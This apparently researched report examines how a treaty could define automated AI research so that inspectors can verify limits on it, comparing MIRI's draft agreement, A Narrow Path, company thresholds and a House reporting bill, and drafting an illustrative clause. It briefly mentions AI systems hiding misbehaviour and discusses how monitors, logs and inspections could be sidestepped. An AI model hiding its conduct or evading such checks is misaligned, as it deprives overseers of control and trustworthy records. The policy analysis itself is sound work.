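# Defining automated AI research in a treaty so that inspectors can check it

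## Automated AI research and the proposals to limit it by agreement

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of building better AI, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster to pursue a task over many steps, now do most of this work. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models for it. In 2026 both companies, the British government and more than a thousand employees of the leading laboratories called for some kind of shared limit on how fast or how far AI development goes.

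States have long limited dangerous things by agreement, but mostly things that inspectors can count or sample, such as missiles and chemicals. Automated AI research is an activity that happens mostly inside computers, where a forbidden experiment and a permitted one can look much the same from outside. A limit on this research therefore binds only if its wording describes something an outsider can observe and record.

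### What AI research consists of, and how much of it agents do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages. The first is generating ideas, such as whether a technique might improve performance or how a model might behave on a new test, and choosing which ones to spend computing time on. The second is designing an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. The third is running the experiment. This can be as simple as launching a program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and people have to watch it for signs of failure and step in. The fourth is analyzing the results, which suggest the next ideas.

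Two features of this scheme make it harder to draft a limit. Chan and colleagues count safety and security research as AI research, alongside work that makes models more capable, and both pass through the same stages. They also treat automation as a matter of degree, from a person using a model to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage, and this scale has no obvious point where "automated" begins.

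Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed measurements of its own automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The share depends on the counting rule. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude, and admits that its tracing has gaps. Other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people did not write all of those either. When the company's leaders include scripts and experimental code, they put Claude's share at 90% or more.

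Nor does a share of code reveal who decided what. On that, the same publication has better evidence, and it differs by stage. Agents are strongest at carrying out an experiment whose goal somebody else has fixed. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing set checks. Claude Opus 4 managed a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code contains, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speedup.)

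Agents have also moved into the earlier stages. Anthropic's researchers gave them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

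The evidence that models can do AI research is thinnest for deciding what to do next. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic's summary is that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

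### Why some want a limit, and why others doubt it

The case for a limit starts from a feedback loop in which AI systems find improvements that make the next systems more capable, and those find further improvements. Many copies can work in parallel around the clock, as long as there is compute to run them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for this loop limited but suggestive. They worry less about the speed itself than that safety research and governments may not keep up. Safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if a system hides its misbehaviour. Human oversight could also weaken, because researchers who no longer work in the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, while agents produce more work than people can review. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that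 tests AI models, told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Others doubt that a limit is needed or feasible. Chan and colleagues grant that a shortage of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations could dampen the acceleration. They add that agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that automation could free researchers to spend more time on oversight. The logs weaken the case for a limit, but they would also help inspectors check one. Anthropic itself notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever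 carries on in secret while others pause could take the lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he does want to slow down. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), thinks the industry's competing incentives could make even a slowdown unlikely.

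### Where the politics stood in early December 2026

Anthropic's June publication was also a political proposal. The company said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had. It said a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but offered no wording for any of these. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the publication was "a genuine call to slow down".

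In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, which they said the world lacks, although people often describe the letter as a call for a slowdown. One comment printed beneath the statement warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

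On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention can keep up. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. The two countries also agreed to a channel for AI incidents, which Stan (2026) covered in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 29 September, the leading American laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

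Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed modest aims for the dialogue: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (2026). The main result he reported afterwards was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Reporters noted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Trump later declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

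The most concrete proposals came on 30 November. Amodei set out five principles for American legislation. The one that bears directly on automated AI research is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to help develop a more advanced one. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports that Anthropic began a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for limits on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards before a laboratory crosses each successive threshold. They conceded that interpreting such standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". They also wrote that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions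 without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards, which is roughly the problem verification is meant to solve.

The same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The summit is in November 2027, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV.

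David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot. By contrast, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that slowing down was not enough and promoted a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from the news site Axios, reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement at the start of December. The negotiators had also not published any agreed text that limits automated AI research. The closest thing to a treaty text is a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.

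### What verification means

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The standard example, and the one Anthropic cites, is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and sent inspectors to check the other's list against what was there.

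A treaty on AI research would probably borrow the same parts. An inspector is someone a treaty body or another party sends to check that the agreed limits are being followed. A declared facility is a data center or laboratory that a party has reported to the treaty body and opened to checks. There, the inspector looks for observables, which are facts that leave a record or a physical trace, such as a log of the jobs a cluster ran or the name of the engineer who approved a code change. The party declares certain facts, the inspector compares them with the records, and any mismatch goes to whoever has the authority to rule on it. That last step works only if two inspectors who see the same records reach the same answer.

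Inspecting declared facilities does not reveal undeclared ones. Anthropic distinguishes detecting a hidden activity from verifying compliance, and calls detection a lower standard but one much harder to meet for AI than for other technologies. Better definitions do little to help with detection. Intelligence services, chip records and electricity bills might help more. A good definition can determine whether inspectors with access to a facility can tell a breach from ordinary work.

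### One sentence and one inspector

A hypothetical treaty clause might read, "Parties shall not let AI conduct AI research." Most people would say they understand it, but an inspector would have to apply it in a declared laboratory where AI agents work as they do at Anthropic.

Inspectors at an AI lab could find agents doing several kinds of work that are hard to classify. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would have taken a person two to three days. This could count as maintenance or as research, because the jobs were training runs and running experiments is one of the four stages of AI research. Another agent might be rewriting training code to make it faster, toward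 a target that a person set. Other agents might be working on something like the supervision problem and designing every experiment themselves. If any of these three cases counts as AI conducting research, the last does, but it is safety research, which many supporters of a limit want to see more of. Inspectors might also find an automated reviewer that proposes no ideas and runs no experiments, but checks every change to the next model's code for bugs before the change goes in.

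Suppose a treaty forbids its parties to let AI conduct AI research. An inspector who finds AI agents writing most of a company's code could reasonably report a breach, because writing code is part of the research. A colleague with identical notes could just as reasonably report no breach, because people chose each goal and the agents only carried it out. The word "let" is also unclear, since the parties to a treaty are states and the agents belong to companies. A government that has banned the practice but failed to enforce the ban may or may not have "let" it happen. The same is true of a manager who never knew what the agents were doing overnight.

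A laboratory of this kind can show which changes came from an agent (with gaps, as Anthropic admits), what ran on the cluster and who approved the work. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies also track what their AI systems have permission to do, how they divide their compute and how many researchers they employ. An inspector could copy all of this accurately and still be unable to reach a finding, because the sentence contains no quantity, event or document to compare the notes with.

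Inspectors could partly check compliance with Amodei's waiting period, because the end of a training run leaves a record from which to count the days. But the rule restricts only one use of the new model. During Anthropic's 14-day trial, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company may still use a model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, while research aimed at making the next generation more capable has to wait. An inspector on day ten would see the same model working in the same code editor in either case, and the purpose of the work leaves no trace of its own. The drafter has to base the rule on something that does leave a trace, perhaps the list of projects that the new model has permission to access.

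## What a checkable definition contains, and how existing texts compare

Two inspectors with identical notes will reach the same finding only if the drafters have already settled the points on which the inspectors could differ. A limit on automated AI research has six such points, and any that the drafters leave open have to be settled by the inspector during the inspection.

1. Whom the rule binds. States sign treaties but companies run the agents, so the text has to name the companies, laboratories and public bodies that each state answers for.
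2. Which act it covers. The act needs a verb that matches something a computer logs, such as starting a training run or merging a code change. "Conducting research" matches no log entry in particular.
3. The threshold and its counting rule. The threshold is the value at which a permitted activity becomes reportable or forbidden, and the counting rule is the agreed way of adding up. Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of its code rises when scripts count, so a percentage limit would mean nothing without a counting rule.
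4. Where and when the evidence arises. A cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, makes an entry when a job starts. A purpose leaves no entry.
5. Which record the inspector may demand, and whether she may copy it or only read it on site.
6. What the parties presume if the record is missing. Without a presumption, deleting the log is the cheapest way to comply.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has good examples of some of these parts, though mostly in its articles on chips and training. It counts FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in two ways and takes the higher total, so a developer gains nothing by switching to a less precise number format. It also includes a presumption that requires the owner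 of a set of AI chips to power them off if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing.

A text can have all six parts and still be a bad rule. Suppose a treaty lets agents write at most half the lines of code a laboratory merges each month. Five tests show what is wrong with this rule.

A limit on the share of code written by AI fits the harm poorly, because the worry is a fast feedback loop that people no longer oversee. An engineer who dictates every change to an agent would break the limit, while an agent that chose all the experiments and edited two lines would not. An inspector could mostly observe the share, because the shared codebase records who made most of the changes. But the limit is easy to sidestep, since an engineer can paste the agent's code in under her own name. Checking would expose very few secrets, because a program could total the lines without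 anyone reading them. The limit would also go out of date quickly. Claude's share at Anthropic has already passed half, and it rose so fast that the limit would have gone from harmless to crippling before most parliaments could ratify it.

Definitions can also become outdated as methods of developing AI change. MIRI's commentary gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system that was state of the art in 2016 and does not fit neatly into today's sequence of pre-training, post-training and use. A treaty written around that sequence could miss whatever replaces it.

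### Why it is harder to show that nothing happened

An inspector can show that a laboratory broke a rule with a record of one breach. To show that it kept the rule, she needs a complete list of the places where a breach could have happened, a complete record for each, some reason to believe that nobody altered the records, and a way to classify every entry.

In a hypothetical month, a laboratory runs 10,000 jobs and an inspector examines 500 of them, picked at random. If 100 of the jobs were forbidden, she has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one was forbidden, her chance is 5%. Sampling therefore works better against a practice that a laboratory relies on every day than against a single decisive run. These odds hold only if the inspector's list includes every job the laboratory ran.

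An inspector can test whether the list of jobs is complete by comparing it with the cluster's total chip-hours. A cluster of 1,000 chips running for 30 days supplies 720,000 chip-hours. If the logged jobs and the recorded idle time account for 690,000, the laboratory has 30,000 to explain. The laboratory then has to account for its chip-hours, which an inspector can check, rather than prove that no forbidden job ran.

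How well this works depends on the act being verified. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing AI is not doing dangerous research. With 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model, so the two look different from outside. But an agent that designs experiments and an agent that answers customers are both finished models running, so this difference doesn't distinguish them. Some research also needs little computing capacity. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

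One solution is to require laboratories to create a record as part of complying. Scher discusses a system in which laboratories register their research plans in advance and the authority reviews them. If a forbidden project then takes place, either the authority misclassified the plan or the laboratory bypassed the register. Bypassing the register is a flagrant breach whatever the project contained, so inspectors can find a violation without judging the research. The weakness, as Scher says, is that it is hard to predict from a plan what the research will lead to.

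### Defining the research by its subject: MIRI's Article VIII

MIRI's draft exists in two versions, and the differences matter to an inspector. The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a "Treaty" that a body called the ISIA administers. The version in the paper by Scher and colleagues is an "Agreement" under a Coalition Technical Body. Article VIII of each version covers restricted research without mentioning automation. The restrictions depend on the subject of the research, so the same rules apply whether a person or an AI agent makes a given improvement to a training algorithm.

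The first category of restricted research on the website is "Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. The other four are training methods for scattered or consumer hardware, AI paradigms other than machine learning, better fabrication of AI chips, and better chip designs. Article II on the website defines methods to include architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), data curation and training algorithms. It excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

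An inspector could use this definition to tell that an agent testing new optimizers is working within the covered subject, and that an agent rewriting the instructions a finished model receives is not, even if the rewriting makes the model much better at its job. But she could not say whether a particular optimizer "would" improve capabilities until somebody had trained a model with it. The definition also sets no threshold, so a change that makes training 1% cheaper is restricted research. A division of the ISIA decides whether that research is also forbidden, by sorting restricted research into Controlled, meaning permitted under monitoring, and Banned. The inspector would need that division's list, which is not in the treaty text.

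The paper's version is narrower. Improvements to general-purpose training count only if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed. It also exempts research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, that does not advance general abilities. This version fits the harm better because it excludes small gains and useful tools, but it is harder to check, since two inspectors can agree that an optimizer saves 15% of the compute and disagree about whether that is dramatic.

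Both versions are strong on whom the rule binds. Each party must refrain from the forbidden research and must also "prohibit and prevent" it by any entity in its jurisdiction, which settles the previous section's argument about whether a government had "let" a company do something. A party also may not fund, host, supervise or teach such research. Scher and colleagues explain that they wanted to cover cases such as a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, where all three states would be responsible.

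The existing texts are weaker on evidence. Under Article II, unauthorized development above the draft's training limits is presumed to be an attempt at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent, but this presumption does not cover research below those limits. To verify the research ban, the website's Article IX relies on interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment and whereabouts, and auditors inside selected organizations. These methods suit human researchers, but an AI agent has no employment status to monitor. Scher points out that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than people, though he adds that intensive monitoring of them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

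### Defining it by the AI's part in the work: *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* is the advocacy group ControlAI's 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence for at least twenty years. One of its conditions is that no AI improves other AIs. According to starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticizes the condition, the plan bars AIs from "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". It would let a coding assistant write trivial functions or correct typos, but would not let a language model train itself by adjusting its own parameters.

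Nearly everything that agents now do at an AI company falls somewhere between fixing a typo and training themselves. One example is the agent that stopped Anthropic's training jobs from crashing. An inspector with its complete log would still have to decide whether its role was major.

The plan limits the ban to "found systems", which it defines as AI systems produced by mathematical optimization rather than by people writing code. Inspectors can easily check this part, since a trained model has a training record. But the definition narrows the ban very little. One reader replied that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, would be a found system. Another called the whole condition too unpopular to implement or, if softened, too weak to be useful. The term "major role" does seem too weak, because a laboratory could describe almost any agent as an assistant.

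### Defining it by speed: company thresholds and "Bare Minimum Mitigations"

AI companies also set thresholds for automated AI research in their policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model meets the lower threshold in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The higher threshold is fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generation's worth of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for models that have sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates and another for models that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost.

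Anthropic's 2025 policy has a threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Its higher threshold, the most exact of the speed-up definitions, is two years of progress at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, made within one year. Anthropic measures progress in effective training compute, which combines the computing power used with the gains from better algorithms. It estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so the higher threshold is growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

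These numbers look checkable and may be adequate for a company's own staff, but a treaty inspector would face disputes over how fast progress used to be, how to measure it now, and what caused the change. Measurements already disagree. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports in 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests its recent Mythos models have set a higher trend for capability growth, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. If the treaty limited speed-ups, the same laboratory would be over the limit on one measure and under it on the other. The cause would also be hard to settle, because a company that doubled its chips would move faster whether or not agents did the research.

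A speed-up is also a late signal, because the models already exist by the time anyone has measured several months of fast progress. That delay is tolerable for deciding when to tighten safeguards, but a ban based on a speed-up would apply only after the models had been built. Each company can also rewrite its policy alone, and later editions need not keep the 2025 wording, so a treaty would have to copy any wording it uses from these policies into its own text.

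Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose two thresholds that came out of a workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They regard agents as automating most research at a laboratory when giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than "laying off half of the lab's software engineers and researchers". This definition is clear and fits the harm fairly well because it captures the laboratory's dependence on agents. But both losses are hypothetical. An inspector can count the engineers but can't observe the effect of losing half of them, because no laboratory will lay them off to make the comparison.

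The paper's other threshold applies when agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. The paper defines each term. Rapidly means, for instance, within a year. Little compute means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and little help means a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic means able to disrupt key government institutions or to kill tens of millions. These definitions make the threshold more precise but not observable, because it depends on what agents could do if somebody let them.

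Clymer and colleagues' thresholds fail as treaty language, but they were meant as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The paper also suggests indicators for developers to track, such as how much code agents write on their own and the length of the tasks they can finish. An inspector could collect these, and although none of them amounts to the threshold, a drafter could set a limit on one directly.

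### A reporting duty: the AI Incident Reporting Act

The closest legal text on the subject is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in June. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill would require developers of certain models to report specified events to the secretary of commerce within seven days, but it would not ban anything. Those events include evidence that a model "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" the research, development or improvement of advanced AI. The duty would apply only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

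The most important word in the definition is "unprompted". It is also the most observable term, because an inspector can look in the log for an instruction. But it excludes most of the automated research that worries people, because agents at AI companies work on goals that somebody gave them. With Anthropic's supervision problem, a lawyer for the company could argue that people prompted the agents by choosing the problem, and a lawyer for the government could reply that nobody prompted the individual experiments. The bill does not define the term, so it does not settle this. "Materially" raises the same difficulty as "dramatically" in MIRI's paper.

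The bill is better on the other parts. The secretary would have to designate the covered developers and models by regulation within 180 days, which would settle whom the rule binds. The seven days run from when the developer knows or reasonably believes the event has occurred, and emails and test reports can help to date that. The secretary could inspect books, records and audit materials, issue subpoenas, order a company to produce what it left out, and impose penalties of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation a separate offence. To protect secrets, the bill would exempt reports from disclosure under public-records laws and bar governments from using them to regulate the company, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a risk to national security or public safety.

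### The six parts side by side

The table compares each text's operative wording with the six parts. "None" means the wording of the limit lacks that part, though some of the texts cover training or chips more fully elsewhere.

| Text | Whom it binds | Act | Threshold and counting rule | Where and when evidence arises | Record to demand | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's Article VIII, website | States, for every entity in their jurisdiction | Improving methods for frontier models, and four other subjects | None; any improvement counts | None | Controlled research is open to review; no named record for banned research | None |
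| MIRI's Article VIII, paper | The same | Narrower versions of most of these subjects | "Significantly", "dramatically" | None | The same | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | Developers, through national laws | An AI taking "a major role" in improving AIs | "Major", explained by examples | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic (2025) | The company itself | A model reaching a level of skill or speed-up | For example, two years of progress in one | Inside the company, partly after months of measuring | None for a treaty inspector | None |
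| Clymer and colleagues | Nobody; the thresholds are advisory | Agents automating most research, or able to improve rapidly | Loss compared with laying off half the staff; one year; 100 times the compute | In a comparison that nobody runs | None, though developers could track indicators | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the commerce secretary designates | A model showing, "when unprompted", that it can speed up or automate AI research | "Materially" | When the developer knows or reasonably believes it | Books, records, audit materials | Order to produce it; daily penalties |

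The gaps are mostly on the right side of the table. The texts concentrate on describing the dangerous activity, and those that describe it best (Clymer and colleagues, and MIRI's paper) are among the hardest to check. Only the House bill gives an outsider a general right to demand records, perhaps because it was written for a regulator that can already use subpoenas and courts.

### Many ways to verify, and no agreed boundary

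Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to verify a restriction on AI research once they had one. Eight are for hidden projects, including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews and sting operations. Twelve are for organizations that have declared themselves, including automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans and signed statements from several employees. Five apply to monitored chips, such as classifying the work done by AI models running on them. The remaining three aim to stop capable models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading, which Scher concedes is not verification in the usual sense.

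He favours automated methods for declared laboratories. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and report only a finding, such as that a file implements a new training algorithm, without showing the file to a foreign inspector. This approach would do well on the test of secrets. But it would need a definition of "new training algorithm" exact enough for software to apply, and some assurance that the reviewer sees all the code and that nobody has tricked it.

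Scher leaves that definition to others, saying he is "agnostic" about where the boundaries of restricted research should lie. He says that how easily software can classify a chip's activity depends on how the restrictions are defined. If a treaty banned all new training, monitors would only have to tell training from the running of finished models. He thinks most realistic definitions would be harder to enforce. His most specific suggestion is that a treaty might allow no more than 5% of a model's training data to be code and require a low score on tests of AI research skill. The 5% limit is a clear threshold with an obvious counting rule. The test score is less reliable because, as Scher notes, nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model is able to do.

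No published treaty text appears to define automated AI research. MIRI's text comes closest to a treaty, but its Article VIII restricts AI research in general. The Institute for Progress would have "pacing" begin by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what thresholds, so that work remains to be done. It argues that the attempt is worthwhile because a threshold might win over some opponents of a limit, those who doubt that automation will ever speed up progress very much. If they are right, a high threshold would not constrain them, so they might accept one even if they would reject a limit as a general principle.

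### Rewriting a ban on recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is another name for the feedback loop that advocates of a limit fear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight and "no consensus on what that should look like". Suppose that negotiators start with this sentence, which is an illustration, like all the wording below:

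> Parties shall not permit recursive self-improvement.

"Permit" has the same defect as "let". The negotiators replace it with MIRI's wording, which requires each party to prohibit and prevent the activity by any entity in its jurisdiction.

The definition needs to name an act that a cluster logs, such as starting a training run, because identifying an "improvement" requires judgement. MIRI's Article II has a usable definition of a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. A run counts if an agent's account submitted it.

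The threshold comes from the word "recursive". An agent that launches one training run has not closed a loop. The loop begins when the model produced by that run operates an agent that launches another. The negotiators therefore allow the first run but not the second. Because agents already launch many tiny training runs as ordinary experiments, the negotiators exempt runs below a certain size. To prevent a laboratory from splitting a large run into small exempt ones, they count runs that continue from one another as a single run.

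The evidence arises at the facility when the scheduler accepts the job. The inspector needs to know which account submitted it, which model operated that account, which weights (the numbers that make up a model) the run started from and which model came out. She does not need the code, the data or the weights themselves. Finally, the negotiators need a presumption, because a laboratory with something to hide would lose precisely those entries. The result is longer than the original and much duller:

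> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from carrying out a chain of two or more agent-launched training runs. A training run is agent-launched if an account assigned to an AI agent submitted it and it exceeds the size in the Annex. Runs that continue from one another count as one run. Two runs form a chain if the model that one produced operated the agent that submitted the other. When a run starts, the facility shall record the submitting account, the model operating that account and the starting weights. When the run ends, the facility shall record the resulting model. The facility shall keep these entries for five years and show them to an inspector on demand. If an entry is missing, the run counts as part of a chain.

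In a hypothetical case, an agent operated by model A submits a run on 3 March that produces model B. On 20 March, an agent operated by model B submits a run above the exempt size. The breach occurs on 20 March, and two inspectors with the same log will agree on this. If an engineer submits the second run instead, there is no breach. If the log entry for 20 March is missing but the chips were busy that day, the facility is in breach unless it can produce the entry.

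Inspectors can readily observe whether a company complies with the clause, and checking exposes few secrets, though the lineage of a company's models is somewhat sensitive. The clause fits the harm less well, because Model B could propose every idea in the next model and write all of its code, and the clause would not cover it unless it also submitted the training run. The clause also has a gap that will probably grow. Developers can improve an agent by giving it better instructions, tools or memory without changing its parameters, and no training run would appear in the log.

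Sidestepping it is even easier, because an engineer can copy the command the agent has prepared and press Enter. The scheduler would record her account, the chain would end, and the entry would not show whether she had read the command.

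## Limits on what agents may do without people

An engineer can end a chain of agent-launched training runs by pressing Enter to start the next one, so a drafter may prefer to limit how independently agents work before that point. Such a ceiling on autonomy could, for example, cap how many hours agents continue without a person or restrict which decisions they make along the way. Of the four kinds of limit, it probably comes closest to what worries people about automated AI research. However, "autonomy" can mean two things, and only one of them leaves records for inspectors to check.

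### What a model could do and what it does

A model's capability is what it could do if allowed, while its use is what a particular laboratory allows it to do and what it does there.

AI agents can be capable of working alone for much longer than they do in practice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The rise was smooth across new model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that existing models could already work more independently than they did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reported a figure of nearly five hours. In a passage of the study that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic warned against comparing the two numbers. METR tests models with no interruptions and nothing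 at stake, whereas real users interrupt Claude, and Claude pauses to ask them questions. METR's figure also measures how long a task would take a person, and the model itself may run for much less time.

Using agents leaves records because they act by sending commands to machines that can log them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that every action passed through a monitoring program before it took effect. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Such an analysis need not expose what people were working on. Anthropic has also studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, using a method designed to protect their privacy.

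Capability has to be inferred from tests, and the result depends on which tasks the testers chose and how they scored them. In their proposed metrics, Chan and colleagues treat capability evaluations as leading indicators of whether AI research could be automated, and use other measures, such as how researchers spend their time, to measure how much of it is automated in practice.

An inspector could check a limit on use from a laboratory's logs, but to check a limit on capability she would have to run her own experiment or trust someone else's. The argument for a capability limit is that use can change overnight, since a laboratory that tightly restricts its agents still has the model and can let it run for a week.

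### Scales of autonomy

The most influential scale so far comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, such as watching training runs for trouble, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. These descriptions aren't specific to AI research, so the same scale could rate an agent that prepares tax returns.

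In September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By its R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and that none had reached level 5. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to judge AI-made work is a risk.

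If Anthropic rated both months the same way, small rating errors cannot explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. A treaty that capped the share at 25% would need much more accurate ratings, because a few doubtful ones would determine whether the company was in breach.

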